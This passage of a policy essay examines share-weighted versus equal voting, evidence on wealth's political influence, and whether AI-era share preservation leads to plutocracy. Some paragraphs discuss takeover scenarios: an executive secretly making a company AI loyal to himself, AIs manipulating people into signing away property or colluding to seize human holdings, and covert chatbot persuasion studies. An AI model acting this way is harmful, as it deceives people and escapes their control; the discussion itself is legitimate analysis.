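The other condition is merger consistency. If shareholders in two companies would vote the same way on a question, the merged company should reach that decision too. Otherwise managers could get the result they wanted by choosing whether to hold the vote before or after a merger.

Giving each shareholder one vote fails this test. Suppose three people own shares in both companies and support a plan for executive pay. Each company also has two other shareholders, who oppose it. The plan passes by three votes to two in each company, but after the merger the same three supporters face four opponents, and it fails. Counting shares avoids the problem. If supporters hold more than half the shares in each company, they also hold more than half in the merged one, because their fraction there lies between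 their fractions in the two original companies.

These conditions still allow different ways of treating indifferent shareholders. Suppose supporters own five of ten shares, opponents own two, and indifferent shareholders own three. The proposal passes if a rule requires support from 70% of the shares whose owners have a preference, since supporters own five of those seven. It fails if the rule instead requires supporters to lead by 40% of all shares, since they lead by only 30%. Simple majority rule by shares avoids this difference because indifferent owners do not affect which side is larger.

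Miller also adapts May's theorem to companies. If a rule satisfies reallocation invariance and May's conditions of neutrality and positive responsiveness, the side with more shares must win, and equal holdings must produce a tie. The number of people who own the shares makes no difference, whereas in May's version each voter counts equally, however many shares they own.

Miller's reasons are weaker for citizens than for shareholders. He notes that his conditions are easiest to defend where people can set up companies cheaply or where mergers are realistic. A citizen cannot create more citizens the way a shareholder can set up companies. When two electorates have no members in common, the usual version of the merger condition supports one person, one vote.

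Shareholders also have more in common than citizens do. Miller justifies modelling shareholder votes as yes-or-no questions partly by arguing that shareholders all want profit and vote to correct mistakes about how to make it. Shareholders who disagree with the majority can sell their shares. The company's decisions also affect employees, customers and neighbours, who have no vote in it but help to elect a government that can regulate it. That protects them less if an AI company becomes more powerful than the governments regulating it.

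Even companies do not always give votes in proportion to shares. Some founders keep shares with extra votes so that they can sell part of the business without losing control. Other companies cap the number of votes a shareholder can have. Miller cites a finding that 15% of the companies in an index of 300 large European firms had such a cap.

### Blockchain organisations

Some groups manage software and money through a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. These groups usually count votes by tokens, which are digital units that people can buy and sell. Miller's first condition helps explain why. Anyone can open any number of accounts without proving who they are, so if each account had one vote, people could gain votes by spreading their tokens over many accounts.

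Token votes can be extremely concentrated. In 2022 the analytics firm Chainalysis examined ten large organisations of this kind and found that in several of them, fewer than 1% of holders had 90% of the voting power. The world's wealth is much less concentrated. The comparison is rough, because one person may have several accounts and an exchange may hold tokens for thousands of customers.

Because people can trade tokens, they can also borrow votes. In April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency for a single transaction and used it to buy enough votes in a project called Beanstalk to pass a proposal that sent the project's funds to the attacker. Beanstalk lost about $180 million. The usual argument that owners have the most to lose did not apply to this voter, who owned the tokens for only seconds.

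Members of a blockchain network who lose a vote can leave by copying the network and continuing on the copy. In 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem, a social network that runs on a blockchain, and acquired a large number of tokens with it. In the struggle for control that followed, several exchanges used their customers' tokens to vote on his side. Many users then copied the software and records to a new network, Hive, and left out the tokens that Sun had bought with the company. Members of a whole society could not leave in this way, because they cannot copy its land and factories.

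Optimism, which runs a network for faster and cheaper blockchain transactions, tried combining votes weighted by property with equal votes. In 2022 it introduced a Token House, where votes depended on tokens, and a Citizens' House, where each member had one vote and could not sell it. Token holders voted on matters such as software upgrades, and citizens decided how to reward projects that had benefited the network. Optimism had no register of citizens, so the foundation behind it chose many of the first ones. A national government creating a similar chamber would already know who its citizens were.

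## How much influence wealth buys when votes are equal

Even where votes are equal by law (*a* = 0 in the weight formula), money can affect which candidates voters hear about, what those candidates do in office and which policies a government will risk. Researchers have tried to estimate the effective value of *a* by comparing what people with different incomes want with what their governments then do.

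### Gilens and Page's study

The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page made the best-known attempt to measure how much influence wealth buys in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy.

1. For each proposal, they estimated the level of support among people with the median income and among people at the 90th percentile, who earned more than nine-tenths of the population.
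2. They recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups supported or opposed the proposal, and how strongly.
3. They checked whether the government made the change within four years.
4. They used a regression to estimate how much each group's support affected the chance of adoption when the other groups' support stayed the same.

Each measure is scaled from 0 to 1, so its coefficient is the rise in the predicted chance of adoption as support goes from its lowest level to its highest.

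| Whose support | Coefficient when considered alone | Coefficient when considered with the other two |
|---|---|---|
| People with the median income | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| People at the 90th percentile | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The opinions of middle-income people predict policy fairly well on their own, but their coefficient falls almost to zero once the regression includes the opinions of affluent people and the positions of interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want, but only because affluent people want them too. They called this "democracy by coincidence".

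Proposals that four-fifths of affluent people supported became policy about 45% of the time, compared with 18% for proposals that only one-fifth supported. So even the affluent usually failed to get the changes they wanted. American government makes it easier to block a change than to pass one, which helps anyone satisfied with the existing distribution of property. All three measures together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

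### How often the affluent win

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien soon reanalysed the same data in *When do the Rich Win?* and found that majorities of the two income groups agreed on about nine proposals in ten. When they disagreed, the affluent got the result they preferred 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47% of the time. By this report's calculation, that difference amounts to only about 0.6% of all the proposals.

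Branham and colleagues found that when the affluent did win, the resulting policies were not consistently conservative. Proposals that only the poor supported passed about half as often as those that only the middle or only the affluent supported.

These results can be consistent with a coefficient of 0.03 because counting wins treats 51% support and 90% support alike, while the regression uses the level of support. The regression also has to separate the effects of two groups whose opinions are very similar. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argued that this makes Gilens and Page's test likely to underestimate the influence of the middle by a wide margin.

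Survey error can distort such a test. Suppose that both groups have equal influence and that their opinions have a correlation of 0.78, as in Gilens and Page's data. If a fifth of the variation in the middle group's measured opinion is survey error, and the affluent group's opinion is measured perfectly, the regression will make the affluent look more than twice as influential as the middle. (This calculation is the author's.) The regression attributes some of the middle's influence to the affluent, because affluent opinion is a good guide to what the middle really thinks. Gilens and Page, however, suspected that their errors mostly led them to underestimate the influence of the wealthy, because people at the 90th percentile are an imperfect stand-in for the truly wealthy.

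Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, compared how affluent and middle-income Americans rank policy proposals. Suppose that 70%, 50% and 30% of affluent people support three proposals, and that 60%, 40% and 20% of middle-income people do. The groups differ by ten points on each proposal, but a government that adopted the most popular proposals first would adopt them in the same order whichever group it followed. Enns found that American policy ends up about where it would if politicians listened to middle-income people and ignored the affluent.

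Gilens replied that this does not give the middle any influence of its own. If affluent people changed their minds and policy followed them, the middle would lose what it now gets by coincidence. The reply matters for a share-preserving future because the evidence comes from a period when both groups depended on many of the same things, including jobs, public order and a growing economy. That evidence is a weak guide to what would happen if their interests diverged.

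Neither side's data cover the very rich. A household at the 90th percentile might be two well-paid professionals, who have far less political influence than a billionaire. In a blog exchange, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* (2026), Enns agreed that influence probably rises between the 90th percentile and the top, but objected to using a study of the 90th percentile as evidence about the super-rich. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Affluent Authoritarianism*, by contrast, defends the original finding and treats opinion in the top tenth as a possible proxy for that of the top 1% or 2%.

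Enns returned to the dispute in *How a Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research* (2026), where he counts more than 8,250 academic works that cite this line of research. A coefficient for well-paid professionals is far too little evidence that the United States is an oligarchy, though many readers took the research to show this.

### Evidence from Europe

Researchers who applied Gilens's method to Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway found that policy in all four countries followed the opinions of affluent people more closely than those of poorer people. This suggests that expensive election campaigns are not the main reason for unequal influence, since campaigns in these countries are cheaper than in the United States, unions are stronger and incomes are more equal.

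The Norwegian result, from Ruben Mathisen's *Affluence and Influence in a Social Democracy* (2023), is especially informative because Norway lacks most of the conditions that Americans usually blame for this bias. Some of the bias may have nothing to do with spending, since affluent people are more likely to vote, and politicians are more likely to come from that group and share its outlook.

In *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, Persson and Sundell (2023) extended the comparison to about 3,000 proposals in thirty European countries over nearly forty years. Governments were slightly more likely to adopt what the rich supported than what the poor supported. The bias seems to be larger in more unequal societies, which is a reason for caution about applying European results to a world where the richest tenth own three-quarters of everything.

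Studies of opinion can also miss who gains from policy. In rich democracies, taxes and benefits have largely followed the economic interests of the middle class, even as market incomes became more unequal. Governments may also have reasons other than the influence of the wealthy for not redistributing more. In Grossmann's *Political inequality isn't responsible for economic inequality* (2026), the political scientist Andrew Taylor argues that poorer Americans care more about getting particular benefits and help from their representatives than about redistribution, and that their representatives provide these.

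### Campaign money

Money can influence American elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs connected to the AI industry spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 midterm elections, according to figures cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

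The industry's donors disagreed about regulation. Leading the Future, the largest network, wanted light rules and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. Public First wanted stronger safeguards and had support from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that it not spend the money on elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million.

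The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite the higher spending on his side. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so the result was not a clear victory for Leading the Future.

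Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge calculated shortly before the November election that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most the industry spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7% in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points.

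Super PACs can make their records look better by supporting candidates who are almost certain to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network, claimed a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (White, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, 2026). According to White's earlier article, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), the crypto and AI industries spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election.

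Other wealthy donors did no better. Elon Musk spent more than $200 million supporting Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas, according to an analysis cited in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026). Paxton lost by about ten points. His opponent, James Talarico, used the spending against him in an advertisement that showed Talarico in front of a wall of televisions playing Musk's attack ads.

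These defeats do not prove the money had no effect. Donors often spend most where their candidate is in trouble, so the candidates might have lost by more without it. Many of the largest donations also went to Republicans in 2026, a very good year for Democrats. Field experiments give better evidence because they compare similar voters who did and did not hear from a campaign. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 such experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), and their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow their party.

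Money can also influence politicians without swaying any voters. White thinks much of Fairshake's power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of what it could spend against them. A member who drops a bill to avoid a $10 million campaign has responded to wealth even if no one spends the money. The 2026 results probably reduced that fear, at least for a while. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was not working.

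### California's tax on billionaires

The wealthy did better on a question about their own property. In November 2026, about 52% of California voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. The healthcare workers' union that proposed the tax had estimated that it would raise $100 billion, mostly for healthcare.

Opponents of California's wealth tax outspent supporters by more than ten to one. Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*, puts their spending at $378 million, which is a lot for a state ballot measure but less than 0.4% of what the tax was supposed to raise. By the author's calculation, if the campaign increased the chance of defeating the tax by just one percentage point, it saved billionaires an expected $1 billion in total. A billionaire therefore has a good financial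 reason to spend on politics even if money rarely decides a vote. Supporters of the tax also stood to gain a lot in total, but the gains would have been spread across millions of people who each had little reason to pay for a campaign.

Billionaires also put a rival measure, Proposition 42, on the ballot, and it passed narrowly, as Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) report in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*. It bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. Owners thus used an election with equal votes to make their property harder to tax. The legislature cannot override the ban, but a simple majority of voters can do so through another ballot measure.

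It is hard to tell how much the spending affected the result. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor, opposed the tax, and so did groups that usually side with progressives, including the state's largest teachers' union. The same voters indefinitely extended higher taxes on incomes above $371,000. According to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026), voters in Washington kept a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado's voters adopted higher rates for higher incomes. Campaigns in those states spent far less. Perhaps voters will tax the rich unless the rich spend hundreds of millions of dollars to stop them, or perhaps voters distinguish between taxing income and taxing assets, and worried that taxing assets would drive billionaires away.

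### Lobbying

Elections settle who governs, but most decisions come afterwards, when few voters are paying attention. Gilens and Page's coefficient of 0.56 for interest groups suggests that organised lobbying matters. When they separated the groups, the coefficient was 0.43 for business groups and 0.24 for mass-membership groups. Middle-income people often get what they want when the affluent do, because the two often want the same policies. They can't expect the same when business groups succeed, because those groups' positions had a slightly negative correlation with middle-income preferences.

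Donors also get meetings with officials more easily. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings between lawmakers and some of its members. These members had all donated to campaigns, but the group told only some offices, chosen at random. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend if they knew they would be meeting donors.

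Access does not always lead to results. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that the side with more money was not much more likely to win. Existing policy usually survived, regardless of who challenged it. But they pointed out that existing policy reflects earlier contests, which wealthy groups may have won. Lobbying therefore seems to work best for people who want to keep what they have, or who want a technical change that nobody else notices.

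### Media ownership and AI persuasion

Owners of news outlets can change what people hear. In *Local News and National Politics* (2019), Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain studied television stations that the Sinclair Broadcast Group bought in 2017. Compared with other stations in the same areas, they began to cover more national politics and less local politics, and their coverage moved to the right. They also lost a few viewers, which suggests that the change reflected the owner's preferences more than the audience's.

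Such changes can affect votes. In *Bias in Cable News* (2017), Martin and Ali Yurukoglu used the fact that people watch a channel slightly more if it has a low number on their cable system. They estimated that watching Fox News for an extra two and a half minutes a week raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.3 percentage points. That is a small change in one person's viewing, but the effect could be large across a network's audience of millions. Few people can afford to buy a network, so this kind of influence goes mostly to the very richest.

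AI could let people buy persuasion more directly. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A campaign has to hire more canvassers to reach more people, but it can run as many copies of an AI system as it can pay for. If no other factors mattered, wealth might soon buy far more votes than it does now.

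Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) got a much less alarming result in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

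The two studies are compatible, because both found that AI can be very persuasive in a conversation about the issue. A wealthy buyer would struggle to get people into that conversation. Most voters do not volunteer to argue with a campaign's chatbot, and those who do can also talk to the other side's. An owner who secretly biased a popular assistant would reach many more people but, on this evidence, change few minds. A one-point change in opinion would have been too small to reverse the result on Proposition 40, even if it had moved the vote by a full point.

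Eight weeks is a short time, though, and people may come to rely on AI systems for most of what they know about politics. Nobody has yet measured what happens when one owner controls the system that a whole electorate uses for years.

### The threat to move capital

Wealthy people can also influence a government by leaving, or by making it think they will. In 1982 the political scientist Charles Lindblom compared the market to a prison, because governments that upset investors lose jobs and tax revenue even if nobody organises a punishment. Investors can have this influence without making donations or hiring lobbyists. Workers have a similar power as long as the economy needs their labour, because they can withhold it.

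The threat that wealthy people will leave is often exaggerated. In *Millionaire Migration and Taxation of the Elite* (2016), Cristobal Young and colleagues used tax records to show that 2.4% of Americans who earned at least $1 million moved to another state each year, compared with 2.9% of the general population. Most of these high earners had businesses and families where they lived.

Billionaires seem more mobile. In *Taxing Billionaires* (2023), Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson studied a change in federal law that suddenly made state estate taxes costly for the very rich. The number of the 400 richest Americans living in states with such a tax fell by 35% compared with other states. But they calculated that most states would still gain revenue from having the tax, because those who stayed would pay so much.

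Opponents of Proposition 40 relied on this threat when they warned that billionaires would take their future income tax payments elsewhere. California depends heavily on those payments, so the warning was credible even to voters with no particular sympathy for billionaires. A country can make leaving more expensive than a state can, and an agreement between countries could make it harder still. The threat also depends on what people own, since shares and software are much easier to move abroad than a mine or a power station.

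### Between equal and property-weighted influence

Drutman (2025), in *Democrats keep saying America is an “oligarchy.” Is that true?*, describes oligarchy as a matter of degree, with no single point at which a country becomes an oligarchy. Present democracies are probably closer to equal influence than to influence weighted by property, though some distance from both.

If Americans had influence in proportion to their property, the richest tenth would win whenever they agreed among themselves, because they own well over half of the country's wealth. Middle-income people could not then win nearly half of their disagreements with the affluent, as they do, and voters could not keep raising taxes on high incomes. Equal votes still greatly affect the outcome on prominent questions where most people have firm views.

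Wealth matters more when the public isn't paying attention, when the aim is to block a change, or when the change would take property from people who can afford to fight it. In these cases, influence in a democracy may depend substantially on property. The poor also have less influence than the middle class, despite having equal votes.

The influence of the very rich is the hardest to estimate. Some surely have hundreds of times as much influence as an ordinary voter, through donations, companies and media. But someone with $10 billion has about 50,000 times the wealth of a person with $200,000, and the elections of 2026 give little reason to think that political influence grows anywhere near as fast as wealth does.

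## Whether preserving shares leads to rule by the wealthy

Equal votes still limit what wealth can buy. Some people think AI will remove that limit, and that a future which preserves resource shares would therefore become a plutocracy even if elections continued. Their argument has four premises.

1. People keep what they own when AI takes over most work.
2. Holdings stay as unequal as they are now, or become more unequal.
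3. Ordinary people lose the leverage they have as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
4. Nothing else gives them similar leverage.

If all four are true, owners are the only people whose cooperation a government needs, and they can get their way on joint questions whatever the voters want.

In a share-preserving future, people by definition keep their holdings, which stay as unequal as they are today. Whether holdings would really survive still matters, because the answer shows what the world would have to be like for shares to be preserved.

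### Would people keep what they own?

Lermen doubts that preserving shares would lead to rule by the wealthy, because property rights depend on force. They are entries in government databases that protect an owner only while somebody powerful enforces them. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they had better weapons. A superintelligent AI might not even need to break the law, since it could persuade people to sign their property away. Lermen also considers a world of many AIs that respect one another's property because fighting uses up resources, but he sees no reason why they would extend this to people.

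Guive is more hopeful in *The case for AI property rights*, arguing that those who could easily seize somebody's property may hold back because they fear being next once seizure becomes normal. This protects people only if an attack on human property would make AIs worry about their own. They would have little reason to worry if they could agree to respect each other's property and take everyone else's, and a single dominant AI would have none.

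Alexander, who expects AI systems to obey the law, considered in his exchange with Lermen whether a chief executive could secretly make his company's AI loyal to him alone. The executive would have to replace the alignment team with accomplices skilled enough to avoid a disaster, hide the change from colleagues, shareholders and the government, and have a large lead over every rival. Alexander thought the executive would need help from other business leaders and officials, who are mostly rich and might keep money for the same reasons as they do now.

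Other commenters were less reassured because a whole company might take control, and new elites have often displaced old ones after a change in technology. A small group would then rule through its control of the AI, regardless of what its members had owned before. That would end self-government, but it would not be rule by the wealthy in the sense used here.

People could also lose their share without any theft. *dos capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, argues that AIs would end up controlling all capital if the law let them own it, because they would earn the best returns. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay expects the human share to fall to about zero, because rapid change creates new kinds of capital and AIs would know before people did which kinds were worth owning.

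These are all ways shares might not survive, so they make a share-preserving future less likely, but they don't show that such a future would be more democratic.

### Would holdings stay unequal?

Trammell and Patel explain that capital needs workers to use it, so saving by the rich has not made incomes ever more unequal. A third hammer, for example, adds little for someone with two hands. As the rich accumulate capital, each unit of it earns less and each hour of work earns more, which has kept capital's share of income in developed countries between about 20% and 40%. If robots and AI can do everything a worker does, they can supply the labor that additional capital needs. Capital's share of income can then rise towards 100%, and incomes become about as unequal as wealth.

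In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone owned the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the income coefficient to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher. The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house doesn't help build or run AI. Company shares should do better, but the richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares and the poorest half own 1%. The Gini coefficient for these shares is probably well above 0.9.

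After full automation, inequality would stop growing if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Even then, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Trammell and Patel expect the conditions on saving and returns to fail. Returns differ partly because richer people can invest in private companies that are closed to small investors. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

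Small differences in returns add up. If one fortune grows by 10% a year and another by 9%, the ratio between them grows by a factor of (1.10/1.09)¹⁰⁰ in a century, which is about 2.5. Suppose the valley's large owner earns 10% and everyone else earns 9%. His share rises from 40% to 62% in a century. It passes 50% after about 45 years, and from then on he would decide every vote counted by holdings. If the returns were 100% and 90%, he would get there in about eight years. (The author calculated these figures.)

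Heirs have squandered many fortunes, and wars have destroyed others. Trammell and Patel think both could become less common, because trusts can restrict what heirs spend and AI might make the world more stable. They also expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones. Poor countries have grown quickly by combining imported equipment with underused labour, but that labour would no longer be an advantage.

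Under this forecast, the rich gain at everyone else's expense, which is worse than preserving shares. The argument that preserving shares leads to rule by the wealthy does not require inequality to grow, since today's inequality would be enough.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject this whole pattern of reasoning. They defend markets governed by democracies as the best institutions even for a far future of advanced AI and space colonies. They compare forecasts of permanent oligarchy to Karl Marx's forecast that industrial capitalism would end in crisis. They argue that early holdings need not last, because people trade. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. An owner who hoards a resource also gives other people a reason to invent a substitute.

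Trade moves assets to those who can use them best, but it doesn't necessarily make anyone less rich. If the valley's large owner sells an orchard worth 5 units, he gets 5 units of something else and still owns 40. People's relative wealth changes when prices move unexpectedly or somebody invents a better product. In the past, a talented person with little money could invent one. If AI does the inventing, most of the gains go to whoever owns the AI. Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which bargaining costs almost nothing, and say that the question of allocation then becomes "largely one of who starts with what".

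A stronger argument is that democracies can break up companies that become too powerful, as the United States did with Standard Oil. But this protection lasts only if voters keep control of their governments.

### Why elites shared power

Rich minorities have given up political control before. Britain's elite extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, although the new voters stood to gain from taxing the rich. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the elite shared power to avoid a revolution.

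1. A rich minority controls the government and sets the taxes. The poor majority can accept this or revolt.
2. In some years a revolt would succeed. The poor would take over the country's capital, although the revolt would destroy part of it. In other years they would gain nothing by revolting. Each year has the same probability, *q*, of being dangerous for the rich.
3. In a dangerous year, the rich can offer the poor money or the vote. There is a limit to how much money they can offer, because people move their capital out of reach if taxes are too high.
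4. The poor know that the rich will stop paying once the danger has passed. If dangerous years are rare, money is not enough to prevent a revolt. The vote is enough, because it lets the poor set taxes every year from then on.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, calls this kind of difficulty a commitment problem. The rich want to make a promise the poor could believe, but cannot do so while they keep the power to break it.

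To apply the model to the valley, suppose the ninety small owners are the poor and the other ten people are the rich. Each unit of resources earns one unit of income a year. The government can tax at most half of all income, and it shares the revenue equally. A revolution would destroy 55 of the 100 units of resources and leave the other 45 to the poor.

| What happens | A small owner's yearly income |
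|---|---|
| The rich pay nothing | 0.17 |
| The rich pay the highest possible tax | 0.58 |
| The poor revolt | 0.50 |

The small owners prefer permanent taxation to revolution, but they would rather revolt than accept payments that soon stop. If they value each year's income 5% less than the previous year's, payments prevent a revolution only if at least 79% of years are dangerous. If fewer are, the rich have to give them the vote. (The example is the author's.)

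A more frequent threat therefore makes the rich less likely to extend the vote, because the poor can expect the payments to continue. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of its time, created a welfare state.

Some history fits the model well. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany. Acemoglu and Robinson think fear of revolution was the main reason poorer people got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, though they accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also mattered, especially for women's votes.

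Elites may also share rights because they profit from other people's work. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) calls the threat of revolution "perhaps the leading explanation" for the spread of secure property rights, but explores a different motive, encouraging investment. Both motives would weaken if most people could neither revolt nor produce much.

The model explains how people gain the vote but explains little about how they keep it. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an elite cannot take the vote back, because they think people are hard to exclude once they have formed political parties. If AI kept the rich safe from revolution every year, the model would predict no new concessions, but it would not predict the end of an existing democracy. Anyone who fears that outcome still has to explain how elites could withdraw the vote or make it useless.

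### What people lose when AI does the work

L Rudolf L offers part of an explanation. He has since complained that many readers thought his essay was about personal savings or inequality between people, when it was mainly about incentives. A state now has selfish reasons to educate its people and allow them some freedom, because this makes it richer and stronger. People can also strike, and soldiers can threaten a coup. He argues that once AI does the work and the fighting, people will depend on the goodwill of whoever holds power.

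Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. People influence governments by voting, and also without trying, because governments need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more. Even a dictator needs people to run the police, and those people can refuse orders. AI could eventually replace them, along with the workers whose taxes pay for the government.

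Workers' share of income roughly indicates how much output they could withhold by striking. In the United States, that share has been around 60% for over a century, and a general strike would reduce output by at least that much, since most machines are useless without workers. If AI could run the machines and workers' share fell to 5%, owners would lose about 5% of output in a general strike.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, connects this to Acemoglu and Robinson's account. Unrest used to endanger the elite's safety and its factories, and AI could reduce both dangers through surveillance and automation. Carvalho presents this as a worst case, not a forecast. In his scenario, the rich could also avoid taxes by leaving the market. A family that owns a car factory pays tax when it sells cars and when it spends the proceeds. If it converts the factory to make robots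 that grow its food and clean its house, it sells nothing, and the government has no transactions to tax.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that human work will lose its value so easily. Even if AIs are better at everything, there may be too few of them to do all the work worth doing, and owners would then pay people to do the rest. Wages could be high, unless AIs also competed for the land and energy that people need to live. But high wages would not necessarily restore people's leverage because, as Trammell and Patel point out, people might still earn a lot in an economy that could run without their work.

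A second disagreement concerns rentier states, which are funded mainly by income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues note that these states depend less on their citizens and tend to respond to them less, and they expect the same of states funded by taxes on AI. Goldstein and Salib reply that a typical rentier state owns the oil itself and needs only a few people to extract and sell it. A government that taxes privately owned AI still depends on the owners, who could refuse to pay or shut down production.

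This reply helps only the people who own AI. If ten people own 85% of it, as in the valley, the government depends mostly on those ten. Their ability to withhold taxes would then protect them from the state and give them power over everyone else.

Goldstein and Salib have two answers. Tax policy affects who owns AI, so redistribution could spread ownership and make governments depend on many people. Even if one company owned all the AI, a majority could vote to take it over. Both answers assume that voters still control the government after their work is no longer economically important. The comparison with Marx raises the same difficulty. His forecast failed partly because democracies built welfare states, but if Acemoglu and Robinson are right, those countries became democracies because workers could threaten a revolution.

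### What could replace the leverage of work

The obvious replacement is the vote. Trammell and Patel, like Alexander, think redistribution should become easier once growth no longer depends on rewarding people for work and enterprise, at least while democracy lasts. People also tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages.

Goldstein and Salib add that elected leaders would have their own reasons to help ordinary people. They rely on selectorate theory, which explains what leaders do by how many supporters they need to stay in power. Suppose the valley's leader has 20 units of tax revenue to spend. With equal votes she needs 51 supporters, and can give each of them about 0.4 units. She does better to build a flood wall that costs 20 and is worth 1 unit to everybody. If votes depend on holdings, she needs only the large owner and three middle owners.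 She can give each of them 5 units, so they prefer the money to the wall. (This example is the author's.)

The same theory suggests how equal votes could stop protecting people. Suppose four owners control the campaigns, the news and the AI systems that carry out the leader's orders. If their support is enough to keep her in office, she will spend the money on the owners, even though the law still gives everyone one vote.

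The wealth that voters want to tax may also have moved abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. She leaves her existing capital in place but puts all her new investment in the other country. Trammell and Patel calculate that with a return of 5% a year, it takes around a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of her capital. With a return of 100%, it takes a year at most. Robot factories could also operate almost anywhere, because they would not need a trained workforce nearby.

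A majority in one country can tax only what stays there, and capital, unlike the land in the valley, can move abroad. Countries can put pressure on tax havens today partly because the havens' economies are small. But if growth came mostly from capital, a haven that attracted enough of it might outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it. Trammell and Patel think governments would have to agree on a worldwide tax on capital, which they expect to be very difficult, although AI might help governments monitor and enforce an agreement.

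The ability to cause damage is another possible source of influence. Trammell and Patel argue that people can have power because they are needed for production or because they can destroy things, and AI may put dangerous weapons within more people's reach. They hope societies can find a way to give people enough destructive power to demand a say, but not enough to cause a catastrophe. They compare this to people going to the gym now that they no longer stay fit through physical work.

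A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* objected in the comments on their essay that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If such threats did work, governments would see a large, free population as a danger and have a reason to control or shrink it.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor can credibly threaten a revolution because they expect to gain from it, since a small owner's income would rise from 0.17 to 0.50. But someone who threatens to destroy everything would gain nothing by doing it, so the rich might not believe the threat. A weapon that can destroy everything may also work as well for one person as for a million, which makes it a poor substitute for equal votes.

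Goldstein and Salib also suggest that rulers who use AI to control people might face demands from the AIs, which could have goals of their own. That might restrain the rulers, but it would give influence to the AIs rather than to the people the AIs had replaced.

Ordinary people could also gain leverage as owners if a government gave them a stake in AI through public funds or universal capital. But that would change people's shares, and voters would have to secure it while they still had the power to do so. L Rudolf L doubts that they would. He cites *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which concludes that large reductions have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and plague, and hardly ever from deliberate political choices.

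### Law that protects property but not votes

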